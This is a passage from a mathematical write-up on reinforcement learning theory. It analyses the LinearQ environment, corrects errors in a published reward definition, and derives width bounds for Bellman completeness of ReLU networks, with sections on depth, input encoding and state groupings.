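| 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 14 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
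| 5 | 13 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 13 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | either |

The best policy never exits early, so the agent walks through all 15 states and collects 18 units. In states 5 to 8, the $Q^*$ values of action 0 (8, 6, 4 and 2) lie on a straight line, but the rewards (7.5, 6, 3.5 and 2) do not.

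The published definition gives a reward of $k$ for action 1 in state $3u+1$, which the tables correct to $k/2$. With $k$, an exit from an odd state would be worth half a unit too much, and $Q^*$ would zigzag. For $u=4$, its values under action 0 in states 5 to 8 would be 8.5, 6, 4.5 and 2, and two neurons could no longer represent $Q^*$. In the paper's simulations, the policy that always takes action 0 falls 1 unit short of the optimum, which matches $k/2$, since with $k$ it would fall 1.5 units short.

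A smaller error is that the reward for action 1 in state 0 is $(3u+1.5)/(3u+1)$, or about 1.04 for $u=4$, although the paper requires rewards between 0 and 1. Setting $k = 1/(3u+1.5)$ fixes this and doesn't change how many neurons a function needs, because it only rescales all the rewards.

### Checking Q*

The claim is that for every $u$,

$$Q^*(s,0) = 2k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2u+1-s), \qquad Q^*(s,1) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3u+1.5-s)$$

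Under each action, $Q^*$ falls in a straight line until it reaches zero and then stays there. The line for action 0 starts higher and falls twice as fast. Up to state $2u+1$, the difference between the two is

$$Q^*(s,0) - Q^*(s,1) = k\,(u+0.5-s)$$

which is positive for $s \le u$ and negative from $u+1$ on. After state $2u+1$, action 0 is worth nothing, and action 1 is still worth something until the end. If the formulas are right, the value of acting optimally from state $s$ is therefore

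$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} 2k(2u+1-s) & \text{for } 0 \le s \le u\\ k(3u+1.5-s) & \text{for } u+1 \le s \le 3u+1\\ 0 & \text{for } s = 3u+2\end{cases}$$

Every move before the end leads to a higher-numbered state, so the proof can start at the end and work backwards, using the values of later states to check each earlier one.

At the end, both actions are worth 0, and both formulas give 0 because the inputs to the ReLU are negative. In state $3u+1$, action 1 earns $k/2$ and action 0 earns nothing, which matches the formulas. The earlier states fall into five cases.

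- **Exits from even states.** The agent earns the lump sum and then nothing. The lump sum equals the formula for $Q^*$.
- **Exits from odd states that lead to $3u+1$.** The lump sum is $k/2$ less than the formula, and $V^*(3u+1) = k/2$ makes up the difference.
- **Action 0 from state $2u+1$ on.** The reward is 0 and the next state is the end, so the value is 0.
- **Moving forward, except from state $u$.** With action 1 the agent earns $k$, and the next state is worth $k(3u+1.5-(s+1))$, which adds up to $k(3u+1.5-s)$. With action 0 it earns $2k$, and the next state is worth $2k(2u+1-(s+1))$, which adds up to $2k(2u+1-s)$.
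- **Moving forward from state $u$.** Here the best action changes from 0 to 1 at the next state. The agent earns $1.5k$ and the next state is worth $k(2u+0.5)$. The sum is $2k(u+1)$, which again matches the formula for action 0. The unusual reward of 1.5 units makes the two lines meet correctly.

These values do not depend on the time step, because the time limit never cuts off a reward. The agent reaches the end after at most $3u+2$ moves, one fewer than the horizon allows. One Q-function is therefore enough for the whole episode.

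### Two neurons for Q* and one threshold for the policy

The formulas above use one ReLU for each action, but a Q-network takes both $s$ and $a$ as inputs and must combine them in a single formula. Zhou and colleagues do this by using the action to switch neurons off:

$$Q^*(s,a) = 2k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-s-(2u+1)a+2u+1\big) + k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-s+(3u+1.5)a\big)$$

When $a=0$, the input to the second neuron is $-s$, which is never positive, so only the first neuron contributes. When $a=1$, the input to the first neuron is $-s$, so only the second contributes. In both cases, the network outputs the correct line.

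A single neuron cannot represent $Q^*$. Wherever it is active, its output changes with $s$ at the same rate under both actions, but $Q^*$ falls by $2k$ per state under action 0 and by $k$ per state under action 1.

The network has nine adjustable weights, four for each neuron plus the output constant. Larger environments need different values for these weights but no extra neurons. With $u = 1{,}000$, nine weights still give the exact $Q^*$ for all 6,006 state-action pairs.

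The optimal policy is even simpler. It takes action 0 if $s \le u$ and action 1 otherwise.

### The reward function needs a wide layer

For any deterministic environment without discounting, the definition of $Q^*$ can be rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A simple $Q^*$ therefore doesn't imply a simple reward, because $V^*(s')$ can jump up and down as the next state changes. In LinearQ, taking action 0 in states $u+1$ to $2u$ leads alternately to a state worth $k/2$ and a state worth 0. The reward is a straight line minus this alternating amount, which can also be written as a line plus a zigzag:

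$$r(s,0) = k\,(4u+1.75-2s) + \frac{k}{4}(-1)^s$$

The rest of the proof counts second differences. The straight line contributes nothing to them. The zigzag has the values $+\frac{k}{4}, -\frac{k}{4}, +\frac{k}{4}$ on three neighbouring states that start with an even one, and its second difference is $\frac{k}{4}+\frac{2k}{4}+\frac{k}{4} = k$. Starting with an odd state reverses the signs. Hence

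$$r(s+2,0) - 2r(s+1,0) + r(s,0) = (-1)^s\,k \qquad \text{for } s = u+1,\dots,2u-2$$

All $u-2$ of these second differences are non-zero. For $u=4$ there are two. The rewards 7.5, 6 and 3.5 give $3.5 - 12 + 7.5 = -1$, and the rewards 6, 3.5 and 2 give $2 - 7 + 6 = 1$, in units of $k$. (The published proof writes $\pm 1$ in place of $\pm k$, which makes no difference to a count of non-zero terms.)

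Now suppose a two-layer network of width $m$ is Bellman complete.

1. By the zero-function test, the network can produce the reward function $r$.
2. With the action fixed at 0, its $m$ neurons produce at most $2m$ non-zero second differences, two for each neuron.
3. The reward has at least $u-2$ of them, so $2m \ge u-2$.

This gives the bound in the theorem:

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{u-2}{2} \ =\ \frac{|S|-9}{6}$$

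where $|S| = 3u+3$ is the number of states. The argument uses only one function in the class, the zero function, and only one of its updates. It says nothing about training, and it holds for any choice of weights.

The same idea can give a bound about twice as large, because the second differences alternate in sign. A positive second difference requires an upward bend, where the slope increases, strictly between its two outer states, and a negative one requires a downward bend there. Neighbouring positive second differences are centred two states apart, so a single upward bend cannot lie between the outer states of both, and the same holds for downward bends. Each of the $u-2$ second differences therefore requires its own bend, and $m \ge u-2$. The piece count of Arora and colleagues gives the same bound, since a function with $u-2$ bends has $u-1$ straight pieces and needs at least $u-2$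 neurons.

Including the states on either side of the zigzag raises the bound a little further. For $u=4$, the full list of rewards under action 0 is

$$2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 1.5,\ 7.5,\ 6,\ 3.5,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0$$

and the non-zero second differences, from left to right, are

$$-0.5,\quad 6.5,\quad -7.5,\quad -1,\quad 1,\quad -0.5,\quad 2$$

One downward bend can account for the two neighbouring negative values, $-7.5$ and $-1$. Every other entry needs its own bend, for six in total. Arora and colleagues also prove that a function with $p$ pieces needs only $p-1$ neurons if its leftmost or rightmost piece is flat, as both are here, so six neurons are exactly enough for the action 0 rewards when $u=4$. The same count for general $u$ gives a width of at least $u+2$.

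The corrections to the published definition do not affect these bounds, which depend only on the rewards for action 0. The misprinted reward and the reward above 1 are both for action 1.

### A layer as wide as the table is enough

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with $n$ hidden neurons can fit any list of values on $n$ different inputs. LinearQ has $3u+3$ states and two actions, so $n = 6u+6$ hidden neurons are enough to represent any function of its state-action pairs. This gives a matching upper bound on the width needed for completeness.

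The proof places all the inputs along a line and switches the neurons on one after another. For LinearQ, a convenient way to do this is to give each state-action pair the number $x = 2s+a$. The pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) and so on then have the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, up to $6u+5$. Neuron $j$ computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2s + a - j + 1)$$

Its output is 0 on every pair before number $j$ and 1 on pair $j$ itself. The weight of neuron 0 can therefore be set to give the right value on pair 0. The weight of neuron 1 then corrects the value on pair 1 without changing pair 0, and so on to the end of the list. If the required values are $y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots$, the weights are

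$$w_0 = y_0, \qquad w_1 = y_1 - 2y_0, \qquad w_j = y_j - 2y_{j-1} + y_{j-2} \ \text{ for } j \ge 2$$

From $w_2$ on, the weights are the second differences of the list. A function whose values mostly lie on a straight line in this order gives most neurons a weight of zero, while one that zigzags throughout uses all of them.

A network of width $6u+6$ can represent every function on the state-action pairs, so, like a table, it is complete for any rewards and transitions. For $u=4$, a table stores 30 numbers, while a two-layer network with 30 neurons has 121 adjustable weights.

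The smallest width that makes the network Bellman complete therefore lies between $u+2$ and $6u+6$. Both grow in proportion to the number of states.

| $u$ | States | Neurons for $Q^*$ | Published lower bound for completeness | Lower bound using signs | Width that is always enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| 16 | 51 | 2 | 7 | 18 | 102 |
| 160 | 483 | 2 | 79 | 162 | 966 |
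| 1,000 | 3,003 | 2 | 499 | 1,002 | 6,006 |

These figures are for one network that covers all states. Finite-horizon methods can instead train a separate network for each time step, and in LinearQ each of these can be much smaller. At step $h$, an agent that started in state 0 can only be in state $h-1$, $3u+1$ or $3u+2$. Each network therefore covers at most six state-action pairs, and six neurons are enough to represent every function on them. But there are $3u+3$ time steps, so the networks together would have up to $18u+18$ neurons, a total that still grows in proportion to the number of states.

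### The 16-neuron policy

The policy network in the theorem comes from return-conditioned supervised learning, which trains a network to predict the action taken, given the state $s$ and the total reward that followed, called the return $g$. The network's output is rounded to the nearest action, 0 or 1.

The dataset makes the relationship between returns and actions simple. Three quarters of its episodes follow the optimal policy. In each remaining episode, the agent takes the wrong action in exactly one state, and these mistakes are spread equally across the states. For $u=4$, the smallest such dataset has 45 optimal episodes and 15 with one mistake. Since the optimal path passes through every state, these episodes include every state-action pair.

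Whenever the wrong action appears in a state, optimal actions follow it, so the return from that point equals the wrong action's $Q^*$ value. For example, in state 2 with $u=4$, action 1 always yields a return of 11.5 units, while an optimal episode yields 14 units from that state.

This suggests a simple rule: take the wrong action if the return equals its $Q^*$ value, and otherwise take the best one. Zhou and colleagues write the rule as a sum of yes-or-no conditions. With the scaling corrected, the sum is

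$$1 - \mathbf{1}[s \le u] + \mathbf{1}\Big[\frac{g}{k}+s = 3u+1.5\Big] - \mathbf{1}\Big[\frac{g}{2k}+s = 2u+1\Big] - 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[g=0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The policy takes action 1 if the sum is at least 0.5.

The first two terms give the optimal policy, which takes action 0 up to state $u$ and action 1 after it. The third term adds 1 when the return equals $Q^*(s,1)$, the value of the wrong action in the early states. The fourth subtracts 1 when the return equals $2k(2u+1-s)$, the value of action 0 up to state $2u+1$. The last term covers the states from there on, where action 0 has value 0. In the published formula, both conditions on the return use $g+s$. But $Q^*$ falls by $k$ per state under action 1 and by $2k$ under action 0, so the return has to be divided by $k$ in the third term and by $2k$ in the fourth.

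Each condition takes at most four neurons, for a total of 16. The threshold on $s$ takes only two, because on whole numbers

$$\mathbf{1}[s \le u] = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+1-s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-s)$$

Representing an equality such as $g=0$ requires a narrow peak that is 1 at the right value and 0 at every other possible value. The tent-shaped function from the discussion of ReLU networks does this with three neurons, so 11 neurons would be enough. Returns are multiples of $k/2$, so the tents must be narrower than they would be for whole numbers, but the number of neurons is the same for every $u$.

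The paper also says that this policy fits the dataset with no errors, which is not quite true. For $u=4$, taking action 1 in state 4 gives a return of 9.5 units. If the agent instead correctly takes action 0 in state 4 and then makes its mistake in state 5, it also earns $1.5 + 8 = 9.5$ units from state 4 on. The network receives the same state and return in both cases but must predict action 1 in the first and action 0 in the second, so no policy of this form can fit both. Similar conflicts occur in every state from 0 to $u$, in environments of any size.

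The conflicts don't affect the policy when the agent aims for the best possible return. For $u=4$, it starts with a target of 18 units and subtracts each reward it receives. As long as it acts optimally, the remaining target equals $V^*(s)$. Before the end, a wrong action lowers the achievable return by at least half a unit, so every example in the dataset with a return of $V^*(s)$ from one of those states shows the optimal action.

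## How far the width bound reaches: approximation, depth and input encoding

Zhou and colleagues prove their width bound for two-layer networks that have unrestricted weights, take the state's number as input and must represent every update exactly. The bound might not hold if the weights are restricted, small errors are allowed, the network has more layers or the states are encoded differently. The published theorem doesn't cover these cases, so the calculations below cover them for LinearQ, using the corrected rewards.

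### Restricting the weights

The class that contains only $Q^*$ is complete at a width of two. Without discounting, the larger class of functions $Q^*+c$, for all real $c$, is also complete, because adding a constant $c$ to every prediction adds $c$ to every value of the update, so $B(Q^*+c) = Q^*+c$. These functions are two-neuron networks that differ only in their output constant.

These hand-picked classes are no use for learning. Writing them down requires knowing $Q^*$, and because every function in them is its own Bellman update, fitted Q-iteration never changes its starting function. The bound still holds for any network with free weights.

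### Accepting a small error

In states $u+1$ to $2u$, action 0 exits to state $3u+1$ from odd states and to $3u+2$ from even ones. For any Q-function $f$, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be its best values over actions at $3u+1$ and $3u+2$. Adding the reward to the value of the next state gives

$$(Bf)(s,0) = k(4u+1.75-2s) + \frac{v_1+v_2}{2} + (-1)^s A, \qquad A = \frac{v_2-v_1}{2} + \frac{k}{4}$$

This is a straight line plus a zigzag of amplitude $|A|$. The exits under action 1, in states 0 to $u$, have a zigzag of the same size.

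| $f$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Zigzag $A$ in $Bf$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $k/4$ |
| $Q^*$ | $k/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-(3u+1))$ | 0 | 1 | $1/2 + k/4$ |

The size of the zigzag determines how much error a narrow network must make. Suppose a two-layer network $g$ differs from $Bf$ by less than $|A|$ at every exit state. The second differences of $Bf$ have size $4|A|$ and alternate in sign. The errors at three neighbouring states enter a second difference with weights 1, $-2$ and 1, so they change it by less than $4|A|$ and cannot reverse its sign. The second differences of $g$ therefore alternate in sign too, and each needs its own bend, so $g$ has at least $u-2$ neurons. The straight line is never more than $|A|$ from $Bf$, so a few neurons can fit the exits to within $|A|$, but any closer fit needs as wide a layer as an exact one.

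For the first update from zero, seven neurons approximate the entire reward function to within $k/4$, whatever $u$ is. Three produce the bends for action 0 and four produce those for action 1, and the action input switches each group off when the other action applies. With $u=160$, the error is about 0.0005, while the best possible return is about 1.33. Even in states $u$ and $u+1$, where the two actions differ in value by only $k/2$, errors of $k/4$ can produce a tie but cannot make the worse action look better. The zero-function test alone therefore gives a weak bound if small errors are allowed.

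But the class also contains the one-neuron function $f(s,a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-(3u+1))$, which is 1 in the final state and 0 everywhere else. Its Bellman update $Bf$ adds 1 to exits from even states but not from odd ones. For $u=4$, the values of $Bf$ under action 0 in states 5 to 8 are about 0.58, 1.46, 0.27 and 1.15. Any network with fewer than $u-2$ neurons differs from $Bf$ by at least $1/2$ at some input.

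The rewards have almost no effect on this. If every reward in LinearQ were zero, $Q^*$ would also be zero and the class would pass the zero-function test at every step. The update of this $f$ would still alternate between 0 and 1 over the exits, so completeness would still require at least $u-2$ neurons.

The error also grows with the size of $f$. Multiplying the neuron's output weight by 1,000 produces a zigzag of about 500, so with unrestricted weights the inherent Bellman error is infinite for every width below $u-2$. *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (2020) proves a similar result for linear classes, where the part of the inherent Bellman error due to the transitions is proportional to the size of the functions. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) notes that bounding the functions keeps the error finite. In LinearQ,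 limiting predictions to the range of possible returns, about 0 to $4/3$, would still leave a worst-case error of about $2/3$.

These are errors at the worst state, whereas the earlier definition of inherent Bellman error averages over the data. If the data weights all state-action pairs equally, exits make up about a third of it. A narrow network is off by about $1/2$ at nearly all of them, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.29 when $u$ is large. In Zhou and colleagues' dataset, exits are rare mistakes. Each exit accounts for one transition in $36(u+1)^2$, so with $u=160$ the root-mean-square error for the same update is about 0.009. The performance guarantee doesn't improve, because it multiplies this error by $\sqrt{C}$, the square root of the coverage ratio. For each exit, some policy reaches it with certainty, so $\sqrt{C}$ is $6(u+1) = 966$, and the product is about 9, several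 times the best possible return.

### Functions that training actually visits

Fitted Q-iteration computes the updates of only a few functions in the class. If it starts from zero and its updates are exact, the large zigzag never appears. The first update is the reward function, for which $v_1 = k/2$ and $v_2 = 0$. These are already the correct values for the last two states, so the exits have no zigzag from the second update on.

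A small zigzag remains in the function for the actions that move forward. After $j$ updates from zero, the function gives the best return the agent can collect in $j$ steps. Whether a state is even or odd matters only if the steps run out just after an exit from an odd state, before the agent collects the last half unit. This changes the function by at most $k/2$, or $k/4$ on either side of a trend. The number of straight pieces in the trend has a bound that does not depend on $u$, so a narrow network can closely approximate every function on this path.

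Actual training doesn't follow the path exactly. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the current function's best values at states $3u+1$ and $3u+2$. Substituting them into the formula for the zigzag gives

$$A = \frac{e_2 - e_1}{2}$$

The next target's zigzag is therefore at most the larger of these two errors. If the network predicts the last two states well, the exits are easy to fit. A network with random initial weights usually predicts them badly, so its first target can have a large zigzag.

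The formula also shows why keeping the weights close to those of $Q^*$ doesn't make the class complete. The update still contains a zigzag unless a small change in the weights affects both end states equally. But the zigzag shrinks in proportion to the errors, so the failure becomes less serious as training approaches $Q^*$.

Zanette bases an error bound on this kind of shrinkage. The local inherent Bellman error considers only functions whose own Bellman error, the distance from $f$ to $Bf$, is at most some radius $\rho$. If the class contains $Q^*$, this local error falls to zero as $\rho$ does. A single number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 summarizes how fast:

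$$\beta = \sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{\inf_{g\in F}\|g-Bf\|_\mu}{\|f-Bf\|_\mu}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the largest fraction of a function's Bellman error that the class fails to capture. In Zanette's bound, incompleteness multiplies the statistical error by $1/(1-\beta)$ rather than adding an error floor, so more data can still reduce the error to zero if $\beta$ is below 1. The proof covers a related minimax method and applies to fitted Q-iteration only when that algorithm converges.

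LinearQ gives a lower bound on $\beta$ for narrow networks. With equal weight on all pairs, a large multiple $c$ of the one-neuron function above has a Bellman error of about $c$ on the roughly $2u$ pairs that lead into the final state. A narrow network misses the update by about $c/2$ on another roughly $2u$ pairs, the exits. The ratio of the miss to the Bellman error is about $1/2$, so $\beta$ is at least about $1/2$ and the factor $1/(1-\beta)$ is at least about 2. Other functions in the class could make both larger.

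Convergence near the solution is a separate problem, because an update followed by a fit can still increase the error. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) uses a smoothed version of the update and weights the regression by how often a near-optimal policy would visit each state-action pair. It proves that the errors then shrink from round to round once the function is close enough to the solution, provided the class contains the solution and some regularity conditions hold.

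### Adding layers

A deep network can produce a zigzag with far fewer neurons than a two-layer one. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses a tent function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12) \qquad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1$$

Applying $T$ folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches the result back to full length. Whatever the later layers compute therefore appears twice, once forwards and once mirrored. Each extra fold doubles the number of teeth at a cost of two neurons. Three folds are enough for states 0 to 8, starting from $x = s/8$:

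| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = s/8$ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
| One fold | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two folds | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three folds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With $q$ folds, a network can produce a function that alternates between 0 and 1 on the states from 0 to $2^q$. LinearQ with $u=160$ has 483 states, so nine folds, which use 18 neurons in total, are enough, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 158 neurons for the reward's zigzag. A few more neurons per layer can carry $s$ and $a$ forward, add the straight trend and switch the zigzag off outside the exits. A deep network of fixed width can therefore represent the reward function exactly with about $\log_2 u$ layers.

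Some growth with $u$ is unavoidable. Telgarsky proves that a network with $L$ layers of at most $m$ neurons has at most $(2m)^L$ straight pieces, and that on $n$ evenly spaced points with alternating labels it gets at least a fraction

$$\frac{n - 4(2m)^L}{3n}$$

of the labels wrong. With 1,024 points and three layers of two neurons, at least a quarter are wrong, while ten folds get them all right. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show that at fixed width the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log u$, even if the network only has to tell odd numbers from even ones.

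The saving also depends on how one measures the network's size. Each fold must stretch its input by a factor of two, so $q$ folds stretch it by $2^q$. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that depth has little or no advantage for this zigzag if size is measured by the magnitude of the weights instead of the number of neurons. The exact scale of the tents also matters, because if they had height $1/2$ instead of 1, the second fold would leave its input unchanged and add no teeth.

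The folding construction is one choice of weights that produces one regular pattern. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such theorems show an exponential advantage of depth "for some explicit functions". Completeness involves many other updates, and the transitions that shape them need not be regular.

We can remove the regularity in LinearQ with a small change: an arbitrary list of zeros and ones, instead of odd and even numbers, determines which exits from states $u+1$ to $2u$ lead to state $3u+1$. The reward for those exits is still lowered by half a unit. $Q^*$ is the same and still needs two neurons, but the update of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-(3u+1))$ now follows the list, and we can recover every entry from any fit with an error below $1/2$.

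An architecture that is complete for every such list must be able to match all $2^u$ of them. Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound then requires $WL\log W$ to be at least of order $u$, where $W$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of layers. At any fixed depth, the number of weights must therefore grow almost in proportion to $u$. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, shows that when the number of points is large enough relative to the size of an architecture, its best fit to random labels is almost always wrong on at least a quarter of them.

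Very deep networks can still need fewer weights than a table. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs networks of width 12 that match any labels on $N$ well-separated points with about $\sqrt{N}$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction packs many labels into the binary digits of a few weights, and the layers extract them by folding. The same method can approximate any list of values in a bounded range. Representing nearly every list can thus take order $\sqrt{u}$ weights in a deep network instead of order $u$, but each weight then needs about $\sqrt{N}$ binary digits. With ordinary 32-bit weights, matching all $2^u$ lists takes at least $u/32$ weights at any depth.

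Even in the original LinearQ, a deep network that can represent the reward may not be able to represent other updates. When the agent moves forward, $Bf$ contains $\max_{a'} f(s+1,a')$. The obvious way to compute this maximum is to run two copies of the network for $f$ side by side, one for each action, and compare their outputs, which takes about twice the width and an extra layer. Enlarging the architecture to fit both copies would also add functions that need the larger network, and updating those in the same way would take two copies of it. This doesn't prove that a moderately deep class is incomplete, but the folding construction gives no reason to think it is complete.

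### Telling the network whether the state is odd or even

The zigzag is expensive because the network has to work out from the number $s$ whether the state is odd or even. Suppose the input also includes the parity $p$, which is 1 for odd states and 0 for even ones. The network can then produce the zigzag by adding a multiple of $p$, and it only needs to restrict this term to the exits. For example,

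$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-u-1+p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-u-1)$$

equals $p$ from state $u+1$ on and 0 before it. Six neurons of this kind produce the zigzags for both actions, and eight more produce the rest of the reward function. A two-layer network with 14 neurons therefore represents the reward exactly for every $u$. The update of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-(3u+1))$ also takes only a fixed number of neurons, because it needs a larger multiple of $p$ but no extra bends in the zigzag.

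The class is still not complete, because taking the best action at the next state can create new bends. Let $f(s,0)$ be a triangle wave that alternately rises for four states and falls for four states, and let $f(s,1)$ be the same wave four states later. One wave peaks where the other is at its lowest, so their maximum peaks twice as often:

| Next state | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
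|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, action 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f$, action 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Five neurons produce $f$ on these states, since each neuron can shift its bend by four states when the action changes. If $u$ is at least 18, action 0 leads to each of these states from the one before it, with a constant reward of $2k$. The update therefore has the same alternating pattern as the maximum, with seven non-zero second differences. All the states in the table are even, so the parity input is constant and cannot reduce the number of neurons needed. By the sign argument, a two-layer network needs at least seven neurons to represent the update.

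A longer wave gives a general bound. With $m$ neurons, the maximum has $2m-3$ second differences of alternating sign, which is more than $m$ when $m \ge 4$. The wave fits into the first $u$ states if $m \le (u+2)/4$. Every two-layer class of width between 4 and $(u+2)/4$ is therefore incomplete, even with the parity input. For $u=1{,}000$, 14 neurons represent the reward function, but completeness requires more than 250.

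An encoding with a separate input for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for the current pair and 0 for all others, does make the class complete, because a single linear layer can then assign any value to any pair. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes this tabular case as the special case in which the function class contains every function of states and actions. In LinearQ, the layer has $6u+6$ weights, one for each table entry.

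## Which is harder to represent: the reward, the optimal policy or Q*

The function class of a Bellman complete network contains the reward function and functions arbitrarily close to $Q^*$, so the more complicated of the two sets a minimum size for the network. The identity used for LinearQ, extended to discounting and random transitions, links the two:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

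By the Bellman optimality equation, $Q^*$ is the reward plus the discounted expected next value. Putting the hidden layers of two two-layer networks side by side gives a network for their sum or difference, so neither needs more neurons than the two networks have together. The widths needed for the reward and $Q^*$ therefore differ by at most the width needed for the discounted expected next value.

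If the expected next value is simple, the reward and $Q^*$ are about equally complicated. Otherwise, either one can be far more complicated than the other. In LinearQ, the reward is more complicated. In other cases $Q^*$ is, because it depends on where the agent ends up after many steps, and applying a simple transition rule many times can have complicated results.

### The optimal policy costs little more than Q*

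The greedy policy depends only on which action has the highest value. When the state is a single number and there are two actions, a piecewise linear Q-function has one graph for each action. Between neighbouring points where either graph bends, both are straight, so they cross at most once and the greedy policy changes at most once. The policy therefore has at most twice as many pieces as the Q-function. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this result to turn lower bounds on the complexity of policies into lower bounds for Q-functions.

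The same comparison works for networks. If a two-layer network of width $m$ represents $f(s,a)$, then $f(s,1) - f(s,0)$ is a two-layer network in $s$ alone with $2m$ neurons, and its sign gives the greedy action. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) covers larger action sets, as long as the number of actions grows at most polynomially with the number of bits in the state. Comparing every pair of actions takes more gates but only a constant number of extra layers.

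The optimal policy can also be much simpler than $Q^*$. Suppose a game ends after one step, and action 0 gives a reward of $g(s)+1$ while action 1 gives $g(s)$. $Q^*$ equals the reward, so it is as complicated as $g$, but the optimal policy is to take action 0 in every state.

### Groups of states

When the function class treats all states in a group alike, the number of groups measures its size, and some of the comparisons have the same result in every problem. Chen and Jiang's result on bisimulation implies that such a class is complete exactly when all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

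If two states in a group have different rewards, the update of the zero function differs between them, so it is outside the class. If their rewards agree but their probabilities of reaching some group $G$ differ, consider the function that is 1 in $G$ and 0 elsewhere. Its update is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the probability of reaching $G$, so it also differs between the two states. Conversely, under a bisimulation, all states in a group have the same reward and the same average next value for every function in the class, so the update stays in the class.

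The functions produced by repeated updates from zero are then constant within each group, and so is their limit, $Q^*$. Every bisimulation is therefore a valid grouping for $Q^*$, which only requires states in the same group to have equal $Q^*$ values for each action. Chen and Jiang call such a grouping $Q^*$-irrelevant, a term they take from Li, Walsh and Littman's 2006 work on state abstraction. States with equal $Q^*$ values also share a best action, so a grouping that works for $Q^*$ works for the optimal policy. Completeness thus needs at least as many groups as $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ needs at least as many as the optimal policy.

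Adding two states, T and U, to the earlier example with states X, Y and Z shows that all these numbers can differ. As before, $\gamma$ is 0.5. In every state the agent can either leave, which gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode, or continue as follows.

| State | Reward for continuing | Next state | $Q^*$, continue | $Q^*$, leave | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | X | 0.75 | 1.5 | leave |
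| U | 0 | Y | 0.75 | 1.5 | leave |
| X | 1 | end | 1 | 1.5 | leave |
| Y | 0 | Z | 1 | 1.5 | leave |
| Z | 2 | end | 2 | 1.5 | continue |

The coarsest groupings that work are:

| To represent | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | TUXY, Z | 2 |
| $Q^*$ | TU, XY, Z | 3 |
| The reward | TUY, X, Z | 3 |
| Both the reward and $Q^*$ | TU, X, Y, Z | 4 |
| Every Bellman update (completeness) | T, U, X, Y, Z | 5 |

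T and U have the same rewards and the same $Q^*$ values, but T leads to X and U leads to Y. X and Y need separate groups because their rewards differ. If a function is 1 in X and 0 elsewhere, its Bellman update is 0.5 for continuing from T and 0 for continuing from U, so a complete class must also separate T from U. Completeness can therefore require more groups than representing both the reward and $Q^*$.

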